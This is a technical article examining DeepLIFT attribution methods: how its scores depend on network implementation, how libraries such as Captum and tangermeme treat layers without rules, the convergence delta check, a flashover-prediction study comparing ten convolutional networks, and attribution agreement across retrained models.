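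This mistake is easy to make when comparing architectures, because different models often come with their own preprocessing. In Shrikumar and colleagues' images of digits, zero was the background. Ancona and colleagues, who call zero the canonical choice, coded the same kind of digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, so zero was a mid-grey. Two papers can therefore both report a reference of zeros but measure differences from different images. Holding the reference fixed across architectures means using the same image for each model, even if the numbers that encode it differ.

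### Does the lack of invariance matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues' case for the axiom is strongest when two networks differ only in ways that plainly don't matter, such as a layer that multiplies by 1 or a pair of units that always cancel. If either of these changes a feature's score, the score partly reflects the network's wiring, and a reader would probably mistake that for a fact about the prediction. Scientists who use attributions to find out which letters of a DNA sequence a model relies on usually want the answer to hold for any model that makes the same predictions.

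Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, about methods that are implementation-invariant, satisfy summation-to-delta, give zero to features the function ignores, and respect weighted sums of functions. Such methods have to integrate gradients along a path from the reference to the input, or average over several such paths, which makes them slower than DeepLIFT.

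DeepLIFT's developers accept the objection but argue that the method is still useful. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) say that DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure and could give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks". They compared it with a version of integrated gradients for hidden units, using a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from their reference values, reset those units to the reference, and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the units' scores. A smaller difference means that the scores better predicted the effect of resetting the units.

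| Method | Mean absolute error, first convolutional layer | Mean absolute error, second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for hidden units, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in convolutional and RevealCancel in fully connected layers | 422.2 | 145.7 |

DeepLIFT with its default mixture of rules reduced the error by about 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second. It took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for integrated gradients, although Shrikumar and colleagues think better batching would narrow the gap. They still conclude that DeepLIFT may not always be preferable, because it lacks invariance.

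These results bear on a somewhat different question from the axiom. They come from one network, and nobody rewrote it to test whether the scores would change. Rescale on its own did about as well as integrated gradients, so the improvement came with RevealCancel, the rule whose scores a redundant linear layer can change. A rule can predict the effect of resetting units well in the network as it stands and still give different scores after a rewrite that leaves the network's function unchanged. The importance of a hidden unit is also specific to one implementation, because an equivalent network may not contain that unit.

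That last point offers a better defence of DeepLIFT than the error figures do, because sometimes one wants to know how the network actually computed its output. In $g$, the branch from $x_1$ adds 2 to the input of the outer ReLU and the branch from $x_2$ subtracts 1, which matches Rescale's scores of 2 and −1. In $f$, the branches contribute 3 and −1, a bias then subtracts 1 from their sum, and Rescale divides that reduction between the two features in proportion to their contributions. An engineer debugging either network could reasonably prefer Rescale's scores for it to scores that ignore the difference between the two computations.

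The defence works reasonably well for Rescale on $f$ and $g$. It is much harder to apply to RevealCancel and the layer that multiplies by 1, because multiplying by 1 does no computation that an explanation could describe. It also doesn't help someone who compares two architectures to learn whether they rely on the same features.

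## Evidence from software: layers that DeepLIFT's rules do not settle

For the operations that Shrikumar and colleagues left open, such as maxima and the steps of recurrent networks, most software uses the gradients unless a developer has written something better. A package typically runs the ordinary backward pass of a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, but replaces the gradient with DeepLIFT's multiplier at the nonlinearities it supports. Keeping the gradient elsewhere causes no error in a weighted sum, where the gradient and the multiplier both equal the weight. In a nonlinear operation that the package doesn't support, the contributions usually add up to the wrong total.

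A DeepLIFT package can go wrong in many more places on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, than on a network of convolutions and ReLUs.

### What four packages do with unfamiliar layers

The original code, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, converts a saved Keras model into its own layer classes. Its instructions list fully connected and convolutional layers with linear, ReLU, PReLU, sigmoid or softmax activations, and the developers last tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, which are now very old. Users whose networks contain other layers can rebuild them by hand from DeepLIFT's classes, but the developers suggest trying another package first. However, only the original code has the RevealCancel rule, which its default for genomics applies to fully connected layers. If a researcher uses that default to score a plain convolutional network and another package to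 score a more elaborate one, the comparison changes the rule in the fully connected layers as well as the architecture.

The PyTorch version of DeepSHAP, which is part of the SHAP library, warns about unrecognized modules (a module is PyTorch's object for a layer or a group of layers). In the forum thread *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user reports the same warning for two modules, Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. Flatten only rearranges numbers, so the gradient is correct for it, but adaptive max pooling takes maxima and needs a rule.

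Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, implements only the Rescale rule. It has specific rules for eight activation modules, three max pooling modules, and the softmax module. Newer Captum code also intercepts functions that a network calls directly, such as exponentials, products, maxima and matrix multiplications. Any other operation keeps its ordinary gradient, and Captum gives no warning.

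Tangermeme, a toolkit for models of DNA, has an implementation based on Captum's. Its *Tutorial A3* explains that this implementation also treats an operation missing from its dictionary as linear. But the implementation then compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output, and warns the user if the difference, called the convergence delta, is too large.

| Package | Rules | Operation without a rule | Check |
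|---|---|---|---|
| Kundaje Lab | Rescale and RevealCancel | User rebuilds the model or changes package | User compares the converted model's outputs with the original's |
| DeepSHAP, in SHAP | Rescale, with further rules for maxima and products | Warning that names the module, in PyTorch | Sum of the scores, on by default |
| Captum | Rescale, with further rules for maxima, products and softmax | Ordinary gradient without a warning | Convergence delta on request |
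| tangermeme | Rescale, with a further rule for max pooling; users can add others | Ordinary gradient | Convergence delta on every run, with a warning above 0.001 by default |

Reusing a module causes a different problem. Captum stores the input and output of each listed module on the module object itself. If a network calls one ReLU object twice, the second call overwrites the record of the first. On the backward pass, Captum uses the remaining record and deletes it, then stops with an error because it has no record for the other call. A ReLU has no weights, so the programmer can give each call its own object without changing what the network computes. The tangermeme documentation lists reuse among the mistakes that make most other packages fail silently. The others are leaving out a custom layer, using a built-in layer newer than the package, creating a layer during the forward pass, and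 calling a function such as the exponential outside any module. Captum's newer code handles many cases of this last mistake.

### Maxima

Max pooling passes on the largest value in a small window. The gradient of a maximum is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest. For $\max(a, b)$ with reference $(0, 1)$ and input $(3, 1)$, the maximum rises by 2, from 1 to 3, but the gradient rule multiplies the change of 3 in $a$ by a gradient of 1 and gives $a$ a score of 3.

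We can get a better score by writing the maximum as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, which uses only operations that DeepLIFT's rules cover. The ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/3. Then $a$ receives $3 \times 2/3 = 2$, and $b$, which has not changed, receives 0.

DeepSHAP and Captum reach the same scores without rewriting the network. If the maximum is higher on the input than on the reference, they credit the whole change to the position with the largest input value. If it is lower, they credit the position with the largest reference value. The scores always sum to the change in the maximum because the value at the credited position always changes. When the maximum rises, the largest input value exceeds every reference value in the window, including the one at its own position. When the maximum falls, the largest reference value likewise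 exceeds every input value.

The size of the gradient rule's error depends on the reference. If all inputs in a pooling window have the same reference value, the largest input differs from its reference by exactly as much as the maximum does, so the gradient gives the right total. In a convolutional network, an all-black reference image produces such windows away from the edges, but shuffled DNA does not. Kundaje Lab says that the error has not been a noticeable problem in its own work, though it prefers a rule that guarantees the right total.

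### Products and gates

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time. The two most common kinds, the LSTM and the GRU, control their memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal. The gate and the signal both depend on the input, so the Linear rule, which requires fixed weights, doesn't apply to their product.

For a product $g \times h$ with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(0.5, 4)$, the output rises by 2. At the input, the gradient is 4 with respect to $g$ and 0.5 with respect to $h$, so $g$ gets a score of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and $h$ gets a score of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The scores total 4, twice the change in output, because each factor is credited with the whole change even though changing either one alone would leave the output at 0.

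Captum's rule for a product uses the average of the other factor's reference and actual values:

$$C_g = \tfrac{1}{2}(g - g^0)(h + h^0), \qquad C_h = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - h^0)(g + g^0).$$

These two contributions always add up to $gh - g^0h^0$, and they are the exact Shapley values for two factors. Each factor receives 1 in the example, but the shares are not always equal. A sigmoid gate whose input is 0 on the reference has a value of 0.5 there. If it opens to 0.9 while the signal goes from 0 to 4, the output rises by 3.6, of which the gate receives 0.8 and the signal 2.8.

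Other implementations divide products differently. According to the Kundaje Lab, DeepExplain, the package by Ancona and colleagues, uses the ordinary gradient, while DeepSHAP uses a rule based on Shapley values, which can assign some of the contribution to the gate. Poerner and colleagues, who tested DeepLIFT on language tasks in 2018, treated the gate as a fixed weight and assigned the whole contribution to the signal. Under this rule, the signal in the sigmoid gate example would receive all 3.6. This total is correct because the signal's reference value is 0. If the reference value $h^0$ were not 0, the total would omit $h^0(g - g^0)$, the effect of the gate's change on the reference signal.

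Treating the gate as a weight makes sense if one thinks of the signal as the content and the gate as controlling how much of it passes. But if a word affects a prediction only by opening or closing a gate, this rule gives the word no credit along that path. Kundaje Lab says it hasn't studied whether the approach is appropriate. Measured performance on recurrent networks depends on which of these choices the researchers made.

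Captum's *DeepLift* documentation warns that the library cannot access the sigmoids and tanhs inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers, and recommends writing custom recurrent layers instead. Captum has no DeepLIFT rule for the built-in layers, so they keep the ordinary gradient. A custom LSTM with the same weights computes the same function but can get different scores, because Captum can apply its rules to the sigmoids and tanhs inside it.

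### Residual connections, normalisation and smooth activations

Residual networks add the input of a block of layers to its output, $y = x + F(x)$. Addition is linear, so DeepLIFT needs no new rule. Under Rescale, with one value entering and leaving the block, the multiplier is 1 plus the multiplier of $F$. But programmers often call one ReLU object several times in such blocks, which stops Captum. They also save memory with in-place operations, which overwrite their input with their output, and Rescale needs both values. Captum copies the input of each listed module before the module runs. In *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user reports that DeepSHAP stopped on a standard 50-layer residual network because of an in-place operation that had earlier produced only a warning.

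Normalisation is harder to handle when it depends on the input. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It computes both afresh for every input, unlike batch normalisation after training. The values 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. The values 30 and 10 also become 1 and −1. A tiny constant prevents division by zero, so a reference of $(0, 0)$ stays at $(0, 0)$.

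Captum has no rule for PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation, so it uses the gradient. When the input is $(3, 1)$, small changes in either value leave the first output at almost exactly 1. Both gradients are therefore nearly zero, and both values receive a score of about 0, although the first output has risen from 0 at the baseline to 1. If the programmer instead writes out the same formula with a square, a reciprocal square root and a product, Captum has a rule for each step. Applying these rules by hand gives scores of 1.5 for the first value and −0.5 for the second, which add up to 1. If the programmer uses an ordinary square root instead of a reciprocal one, part of the calculation falls back on the gradient, because Captum has no rule for the ordinary square root.

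Smooth activations need no new rule in principle. GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, has one input, so the Rescale ratio can serve as its multiplier, and Captum includes it. A ReLU's multiplier always lies between 0 and 1, but GELU's can be negative because its output dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. For example, as the input rises from −3 to −0.75, the output falls from about 0 to −0.17.

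A package can still lack a rule for an activation that a network uses. Captum, for example, has no rule for SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. SiLU's output rises by 1.76 between a reference of 0 and an input of 2, but the gradient rule gives a contribution of 2.18. If the programmer writes the activation as a product of $x$ and a sigmoid, Captum's rules for those two operations give the correct 1.76.

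In all these cases, the scores depend on which library functions the programmer called, even when the layers are mathematically identical and have the same weights. A comparison of architectures that takes each model from a different public repository can include this effect without anyone noticing.

### Attention

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in a text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by every key to get a row of scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A token can therefore affect the output through its value or by changing the weights. Two of the steps, multiplying queries by keys and weights by values, are products in which both factors vary with the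 input.

Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, applied DeepLIFT to a BERT model trained to find answers in a paragraph. The model is a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. At the time, PyTorch did not support the overrides they needed for modules as complex as BERT's, so they rewrote the backward pass. They also changed the propagation algorithm, because computing the multipliers during the forward pass took too much memory. For the question of when Beyoncé started becoming popular, they report high scores on separators in the early layers, then on punctuation, and finally on the tokens of the answer, "late 1990s".

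These results are hard to interpret as evidence about DeepLIFT. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta do not give their rules for the products and the softmax, and they report no convergence delta. They also treat a high score as high attention, although a contribution to the output and an attention weight are different quantities.

Captum's current source code has a rule for the matrix multiplications in attention. The rule extends the formula for a product by averaging each matrix with its reference version, and it applies when the program multiplies the matrices in separate steps. PyTorch also offers a fused function that does the whole attention calculation. Captum has no rule for this function, so it leaves the function's gradient unchanged.

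Softmax is more troublesome because each weight depends on all the scores, and Captum has two rules for it. One applies to the softmax module and attributes the change in each weight to that weight's own score. The other applies when the program calls softmax as a function. The second rule breaks the calculation into steps, starting by subtracting the largest score from every score to prevent very large exponentials. This subtraction doesn't change the weights.

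The rules can give opposite results. For example, if two scores change from $(0, 0)$ on the reference to $(2, 0.01)$ on the input, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88, almost entirely because the first score rose by 2.

- The module's rule gives all 0.38 to the first score.
- In the function's version, the first score after the subtraction is 0 on both the reference and the input, so it receives nothing. The second score goes from 0 to −1.99 after the subtraction, and receives all 0.38 for an actual change of 0.01.

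Both versions have the correct total. If the second score does not change, the function's version assigns 0 to both scores, so the total is wrong by 0.38. The module's rule has a similar weakness for the second weight, which falls by 0.38. It attributes this whole fall to the second score, which changed by 0.01, so the multiplier is −38.

Multipliers of this kind may explain a report about an earlier version of Captum, preserved in Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*. A user changed BERT's code to declare softmax as a module, so that Captum would recognise it and apply a DeepLIFT rule. The convergence delta then worsened from −1.93 to about −12.4 million on the same inputs. Dividing by a very small change in a score produces a very large multiplier, and nothing cancels it if other layers still break the summation. The user pointed out that the model had other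 undeclared activations, so softmax may not have been the only cause.

### The convergence delta

For an input $x$, a reference $x'$ and attributions $a_i$, the convergence delta is

$$\delta = \sum_i a_i - \big[F(x) - F(x')\big].$$

The name "convergence delta" is misleading because DeepLIFT doesn't run repeatedly until it converges. Summation-to-delta requires $\delta$ to be zero, apart from rounding error. One test in tangermeme's tutorial replaced the Rescale rule with the ordinary gradient at every ReLU of Beluga, a network that predicts protein binding from DNA. The deltas for 20 references rose from less than 0.001 to between 1.8 and 12.1.

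Tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* describes a more realistic failure with BPNet, a convolutional model that takes 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how much of a protein binds there and where. Explaining the amount involves only standard layers, and Captum and tangermeme gave the same attributions, with deltas of around one ten-millionth. Explaining the positions also requires reducing 1,000 outputs to a single number. The developer did this with a layer that multiplied each logit by its softmax probability and added up the results, but neither package had a rule for that layer.

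The deltas were then between 0.66 and 1.40. Tangermeme gave a warning, and Captum returned the same attributions without one. After the developer registered the layer as a nonlinearity, tangermeme's deltas fell below one millionth. Captum has no option for registering a layer, so the developer had to edit its internal list. The test used an older version of Captum, and the newer rule for products would probably change the result.

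The faulty attributions looked plausible, and someone who judged attributions by whether they highlighted a known binding site would have preferred them to the corrected ones. For a sequence containing AGATAAG, a strong binding site for the protein GATA2, both versions highlighted the site, but the corrected scores were smaller. For a sequence containing the weaker site GATAA, the faulty attributions showed a clear signal that vanished after the correction. The network predicted an almost flat binding pattern for that sequence, so there was little to explain.

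A large delta can also occur when the multipliers are correct. The same notebook applied a common correction for DNA, which accounts for the fact that one letter at a position excludes the other three. Captum computed its delta after this correction and reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8, even though the multipliers were right. Rounding can also increase the delta. Beluga's deltas reached 0.0005 on a GPU, compared with about 0.000001 on a CPU. Tangermeme's developer suggests rerunning a few examples on a CPU to tell rounding from a missing rule, and judging the delta relative to the size of the prediction.

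Averaging over references can hide a failure. DeepSHAP's attributions should add up to the output minus the average output on the background inputs, so a gap of +1 for one background input cancels a gap of −1 for another. Computing the gap for each reference separately, as tangermeme does, is therefore safer. Some users turn off DeepSHAP's additivity check altogether, as the forecasting package Flow Forecast does in *Source code for flood_forecast.explain_model_output*.

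A delta of zero, however, doesn't determine how the credit should be divided, as two of Captum's rules show. Let $a$ and $b$ go from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 2.9)$, so that their maximum rises by 3. If the network takes the maximum by max pooling, $a$ receives 3 and $b$ receives 0. If it calls the function for the maximum of two tensors, Captum averages the credit over the two orders in which $a$ and $b$ could change, so $a$ receives 1.55 and $b$ receives 1.45. The delta is zero in both cases, so two networks with identical weights and outputs could pass the check and still appear to rely on different features.

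## A parametric experiment: ten convolutional networks that predict flashover

The most direct evidence on how architecture affects DeepLIFT comes from fire research. In *Examining the Effects of Deep Learning Model Structure on Model Interpretability*, Tam, Fan and colleagues (2024) applied DeepLIFT to a time-series classifier and considered ten convolutional network structures. They report that changes in structure had minor effects on the attributions in the temporal direction and negligible effects in the spatial direction, but that the convolutional layers must be kept fixed to avoid discrepancies. The abstract doesn't list the ten structures or their accuracies, specify DeepLIFT's reference input, or give a figure for how closely the attributions agreed.

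### Predicting flashover from heat detectors

Flashover is the near-simultaneous ignition of everything flammable in a room. It typically begins at about 600 °C, and firefighters in a smoky building can easily miss its warning signs. According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, most heat detectors work only up to about 150 °C, so the detector nearest the fire fails well before flashover. A network that predicts flashover has to use the readings from before that detector fails and those from detectors elsewhere in the building.

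Real fires are too expensive to stage by the thousand, so researchers simulate them. Tam, Fu and colleagues describe the data for an earlier model, P-Flashv2, in *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*. They simulated more than 110,000 fires in a one-storey house with seven rooms, counting the hallway, and put one detector just below the ceiling of each room. The fires differed in what was burning, where it was, how fast the fire grew and which doors and windows were open. To imitate real detectors, they removed the readings above a temperature limit.

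Such data form a grid with one row per detector and one column per time step. The network predicts from the grid whether flashover is about to occur, and DeepLIFT assigns an attribution to each reading. Comparing attributions along a row (the temporal direction) shows which moments mattered to the prediction, while comparing them across rows (the spatial direction) shows which detectors, and therefore which rooms, mattered.

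The missing readings complicate the choice of reference because a programmer has to fill the empty cells with some number. If that number is 0 and the reference is a grid of zeros, every empty cell scores 0, even if the network treats a detector's failure as a strong sign of fire. With a reference of 20 °C, the same cell differs from its reference by −20 °C and can receive a nonzero score. If the programmer instead repeats the last reading of 150 °C, the difference is 130 °C. The ten networks therefore need the same reference and the same coding of empty cells.

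Members of this research group have built flashover models with quite different architectures. Tam, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced FlashNet in *A Spatial Temporal Graph Neural Network Model for Predicting Flashover*. FlashNet treats rooms as linked points in a graph so that it can handle unfamiliar floorplans. NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* gives the size of FlashNet's data set. Fan, Tam and colleagues (2023) built xFlashNet from convolutional layers in *An explainable machine learning based flashover prediction model*.

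| Model | Architecture | Simulated fires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Flashv2 | Recurrent network with attention | More than 110,000 in one house | 87.7% with 30 seconds' warning, 89.5% with 60 |
| FlashNet | Graph convolutional network | More than 41,000 in 17 kinds of building | Up to 92.1% with 30 seconds' warning |
| xFlashNet | Convolutional network with residual connections | More than 17,000 | About 92.9% |

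These accuracies come from different data, so they can't be used to rank the models. Still, several architectures seem workable, and a fire researcher choosing among them would want to know whether the choice affects the explanation. The 2024 experiment tested this only for convolutional networks. Recurrent networks could well behave differently because they have gates.

### Comparison with Grad-CAM and dCAM

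Tam and colleagues also benchmarked DeepLIFT against Grad-CAM and a method called dCAM. Both descend from class activation mapping (CAM), which requires a network that ends in global average pooling, a layer that replaces each feature map with its average. In a network for time series, a feature map $m$ is a row of numbers $A_{m,t}$, one for each time $t$. Apart from a constant factor, the logit for class $c$ is then

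$$z_c = \sum_m w_m^c \sum_t A_{m,t} = \sum_t \Big( \sum_m w_m^c A_{m,t} \Big),$$

where $w_m^c$ is the weight from map $m$ to the class. The quantity in brackets is the CAM value at time $t$.

An ordinary convolutional network for time series combines all the detectors in its first layer. Its feature maps have a time axis but no detector axis, so CAM can highlight a moment but not a detector. Grad-CAM uses the same maps, so it has the same limit. With global average pooling the two are almost the same method, since the gradient of the logit is constant along each map and proportional to $w_m^c$.

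Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, developed a way around this. The simplest fix is to slide each convolution along one detector at a time, which keeps the detectors apart all the way to the last map. But the convolutions then can't pick up a pattern that involves two detectors, and in tests on public data sets this version was about 0.05 less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network. Boniol and colleagues kept the detectors together and changed their order instead:

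1. They stack several copies of the series, each with the detectors in a different order. For detectors A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB.
2. The convolutions process each copy separately, so every copy has its own CAM.
3. They shuffle the detectors and repeat this, using 100 random orders in their experiments, without retraining the network.
4. For each detector and moment, they average the CAM values for each position that the detector can occupy in the order.
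5. The detector's score is the variance of these averages across positions, multiplied by the overall average activation at that moment.

Suppose there are four detectors. If one detector's averages are 2, 2, 2 and 2, its position makes no difference, so its variance and score are 0. If another detector's averages are 5, 1, 1 and 1, its variance is 3 and the method marks it as important.

Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM on series into which they had planted patterns. In one test, the classes differed in whether two of the dimensions, which correspond to detectors here, contained a pattern. In the other, the classes differed in whether two patterns occurred at the same time, which a network can discover only by comparing dimensions. The researchers conclude that dCAM is the only viable CAM-family method for finding such features in multidimensional series.

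dCAM and DeepLIFT measure different things. A dCAM score reflects how much the activation depends on a detector's place in the order, and the scores, unlike DeepLIFT's, do not add up to a change in output. If the two methods highlight different readings, neither is necessarily wrong.

Tam and colleagues found that DeepLIFT can provide precise attributions in both directions. Some of that precision comes from the method itself, because DeepLIFT assigns a number to every reading regardless of what the network's feature maps look like. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of the attributions' resolution than of their correctness, since detailed attributions can still be wrong.

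Comparing dCAM with DeepLIFT also involves architecture, because dCAM needs a network that accepts the stacked copies. If researchers compute dCAM on one network and DeepLIFT on another, the maps may differ because the networks differ. They can avoid this by also applying DeepLIFT to the dCAM network. Each reading appears once in every copy, and copying is linear, so the reading's attribution is the sum of its copies' scores. DeepLIFT is also more practical for studying architecture, because it doesn't require global average pooling and works on networks that dCAM can't handle.

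### Minor, negligible and the convolutional layers

Let $a_{d,t}$ be the attribution of detector $d$ at time $t$. One natural way to separate the two directions is to add up the grid along each axis:

$$T_t = \sum_d a_{d,t}, \qquad S_d = \sum_t a_{d,t}.$$

The first total shows when the evidence arose, and the second shows where. Both sets of totals add up to the same change in output. But two networks can have the same totals in both sets and still have different attributions, as in this invented example.

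| | Network 1, early | Network 1, late | Network 2, early | Network 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In both networks, the attributions total 4 for each detector and 4 for each moment. But early in the fire, the first network relies mostly on the kitchen detector and the second on the bedroom detector. Small effects on the detector totals and the moment totals would not rule out a reversal like this, so a comparison should include the attribution for each detector at each moment.

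The advice to keep the convolutional layers fixed limits the other two observations, but the wording is unclear about how much. The effects may have been minor across all ten structures, with the convolutional layers causing most of the variation, or they may be minor only when the convolutional layers stay the same. Either way, the experiment doesn't support a claim that architecture is irrelevant to DeepLIFT, because the convolutional layers are the core of a convolutional network, and fixing them leaves mainly the later layers free to vary.

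There is a plausible reason why the convolutional layers would matter more. They determine how long a stretch of time a unit can respond to. If convolutions with kernel lengths $k_1, \dots, k_L$ follow one another without skipping positions, a unit in the last layer depends on

$$1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)$$

time steps. The networks that Boniol and colleagues used illustrate the range. Their plain network has five layers with kernels of length 3, which gives 11 steps. Their residual network has three blocks with kernels of 8, 5 and 3, which gives 40.

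If global average pooling follows, the logit is a sum of terms that each depend on one such window. The plain network could then count a jump in the kitchen and a rise in the hallway 30 steps later as separate evidence, but it couldn't learn that the combination is especially dangerous. If the residual network learned this, as it could, the two networks' attributions ought to differ. Adding units to a fully connected layer near the output doesn't change the windows.

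This explanation of the fire networks is a guess, but an experiment that varied the number of filters and the kernel length separately could test it. Adding filters to a convolutional layer changes its capacity but not its window, while a longer kernel changes both. An engineer advised to keep "the convolutional layers" fixed can't tell whether that means the number of filters, the kernel length, or both.

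The data may also explain why the effects were larger in time than in space. Temperatures change smoothly over time, so consecutive readings are nearly interchangeable. If two consecutive readings are both 100 above their reference, the logits $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ all rise by 200. But DeepLIFT attributes the whole rise to $x_1$ for the first logit, to $x_2$ for the second, and equally to both for the third. Networks that predict equally well can therefore place their attributions at slightly different times, and a shift of one or two steps looks minor on a plot.

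Detectors in different rooms are less interchangeable than neighbouring moments. The one in the burning room normally heats up first, and any accurate network probably relies on it. Having one detector per room could therefore explain why the spatial effects were negligible. With two detectors side by side, networks could divide the credit between them in as many ways as between neighbouring moments.

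### Choosing DeepLIFT's settings

A companion study, *Towards Better Understanding of Deep Learning Model for Time Series Forecasting* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2024), applied DeepLIFT to one flashover forecasting model. It adapted evaluation metrics to time series and used them to find the best parameter settings for that model and to check that the attributions were relevant to its decisions. It concluded that the attributions were reliable enough to interpret the model. NIST makes the stronger claim that DeepLIFT accurately shows where and when the AI is paying attention.

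Using metrics is a clear improvement on judging attributions by whether they look sensible. But settings chosen for their score on a metric will look good on that metric, so the check is more convincing on fires that weren't used to choose them. Many of these metrics also replace the readings with the highest attributions and measure how much the output changes. In a smooth temperature curve, this can create sudden jumps unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it handles an ordinary fire.

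The settings also matter when comparing structures. Settings that suit one network may suit another poorly, but if researchers choose different settings for each network, the attributions may differ because of the settings. It is cleaner to use the same settings for every network, then repeat the whole comparison with a second choice of settings to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Repeated runs, measures of agreement and a single task

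The abstract doesn't mention repeated training runs, which would be needed to separate the effect of structure from chance. If Tam and colleagues trained each structure only once, the small effects they found would still be fairly informative, because the differences between single runs include random variation and were small anyway. The discrepancies between networks with different convolutional layers would be harder to interpret, since one unlucky run could have caused some of them.

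It is practical to train networks of this size repeatedly. Boniol and colleagues ran each method ten times on their public data sets and averaged the accuracies. Training each of the ten flashover networks ten times would take 100 runs and show how much the attributions vary among networks with the same structure.

"Minor" and "negligible" also need a scale. Heat maps are a poor one if the software normalizes each map to its own maximum, because attributions of 4, 2 and 1 then look the same as attributions of 40, 20 and 10. A correlation also ignores this difference in size, but it gives a number that others can check. Agreement on the most important detector is weak evidence by itself, because two networks that each picked one of the seven detectors at random would agree one time in seven.

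All ten networks also address one task, and if they were trained on the same simulations, they could make the same mistakes. NIST reports that the group's first flashover model, P-Flash, correctly predicted flashover a minute ahead in about 86% of simulated test fires. The researchers then tested it on data from 13 real fires in a house of the same design, with up to 30 seconds' warning. It did well when the fire began in an open area such as the kitchen, but it almost never predicted flashover when the fire began in a closed bedroom. Temperatures in the real fires had risen nearly twice as fast as in the simulations. Ten networks trained on those simulations could have relied on nearly the same readings and still all failed to predict flashover in the bedroom fires.

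## Comparisons of retrained networks: architecture against chance

The abstract of the flashover experiment does not report how much attributions vary between training runs of the same architecture. Other researchers have measured this variation by training one architecture repeatedly, and a few have also compared architectures.

Equally accurate models often rely on different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found that how much explanations differ depends partly on how the models' hyperparameters are tuned and which measure of agreement is used.

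### Agreement within and between architectures

In a sound comparison, researchers train several architectures on the same data, each several times with different seeds. A seed is the number that determines the initial weights, the order of the data and other random choices. They use one attribution method and one reference throughout. They calculate how well attributions agree between runs of the same architecture and between runs of different architectures.

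The networks should also be about equally accurate, since a poor network may give odd attributions only because it has learned little. How close their accuracies must be is a choice. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) sets a tolerance for performance, compares integrated gradients only among models within it, and repeats the comparison for other tolerances.

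The usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation. One sorts the features by attribution in each network and compares their positions. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose four features have attributions of 5, 3, 2 and 1 in one network and 4, 1, 3 and 2 in another. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 2, 3. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

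Rank correlation gives the unimportant features at the bottom of each list as much weight as those at the top. Many researchers therefore also compare the top few features from each list, often by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three features have a similarity of 3/7, or 0.43.

In an invented example, attributions have an average rank correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same architecture and 0.6 between runs of different architectures. Architecture then accounts for the drop of 0.2. The remaining 0.2 of the distance from perfect agreement is present even between runs of the same architecture. If one architecture is more consistent than the other, a fair baseline lies somewhere between their two within-architecture correlations.

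If each run's attributions are a fixed pattern plus independent noise, averaging them over many seeds before comparing architectures removes the noise and raises the agreement between the two architectures from 0.6 to about 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. (This is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks.) Two averages from the same architecture would agree almost perfectly, so 0.75 should be compared with a number close to 1. Comparing it with the single-run figure of 0.8 would wrongly suggest that architecture hardly matters.

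*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) illustrates this problem. Balfaqih and Arief trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by truck and ship, and computed explanations for 20 retrainings of each. They used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a model's outputs on many partly replaced inputs, without using the model's internals. Two kinds of tree ensemble had average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 with their own retrained copies. After averaging over the 20 runs, different kinds of model had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with one another. Averaging reduces the variation from retraining, so these higher correlations do not show that the tree ensembles agreed better with other models than with their own retrained copies.

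Most of the 47 features also have little influence on any of the models, which raises the correlations. For the five most important features, the mean similarity between different models was only 0.44, even after averaging.

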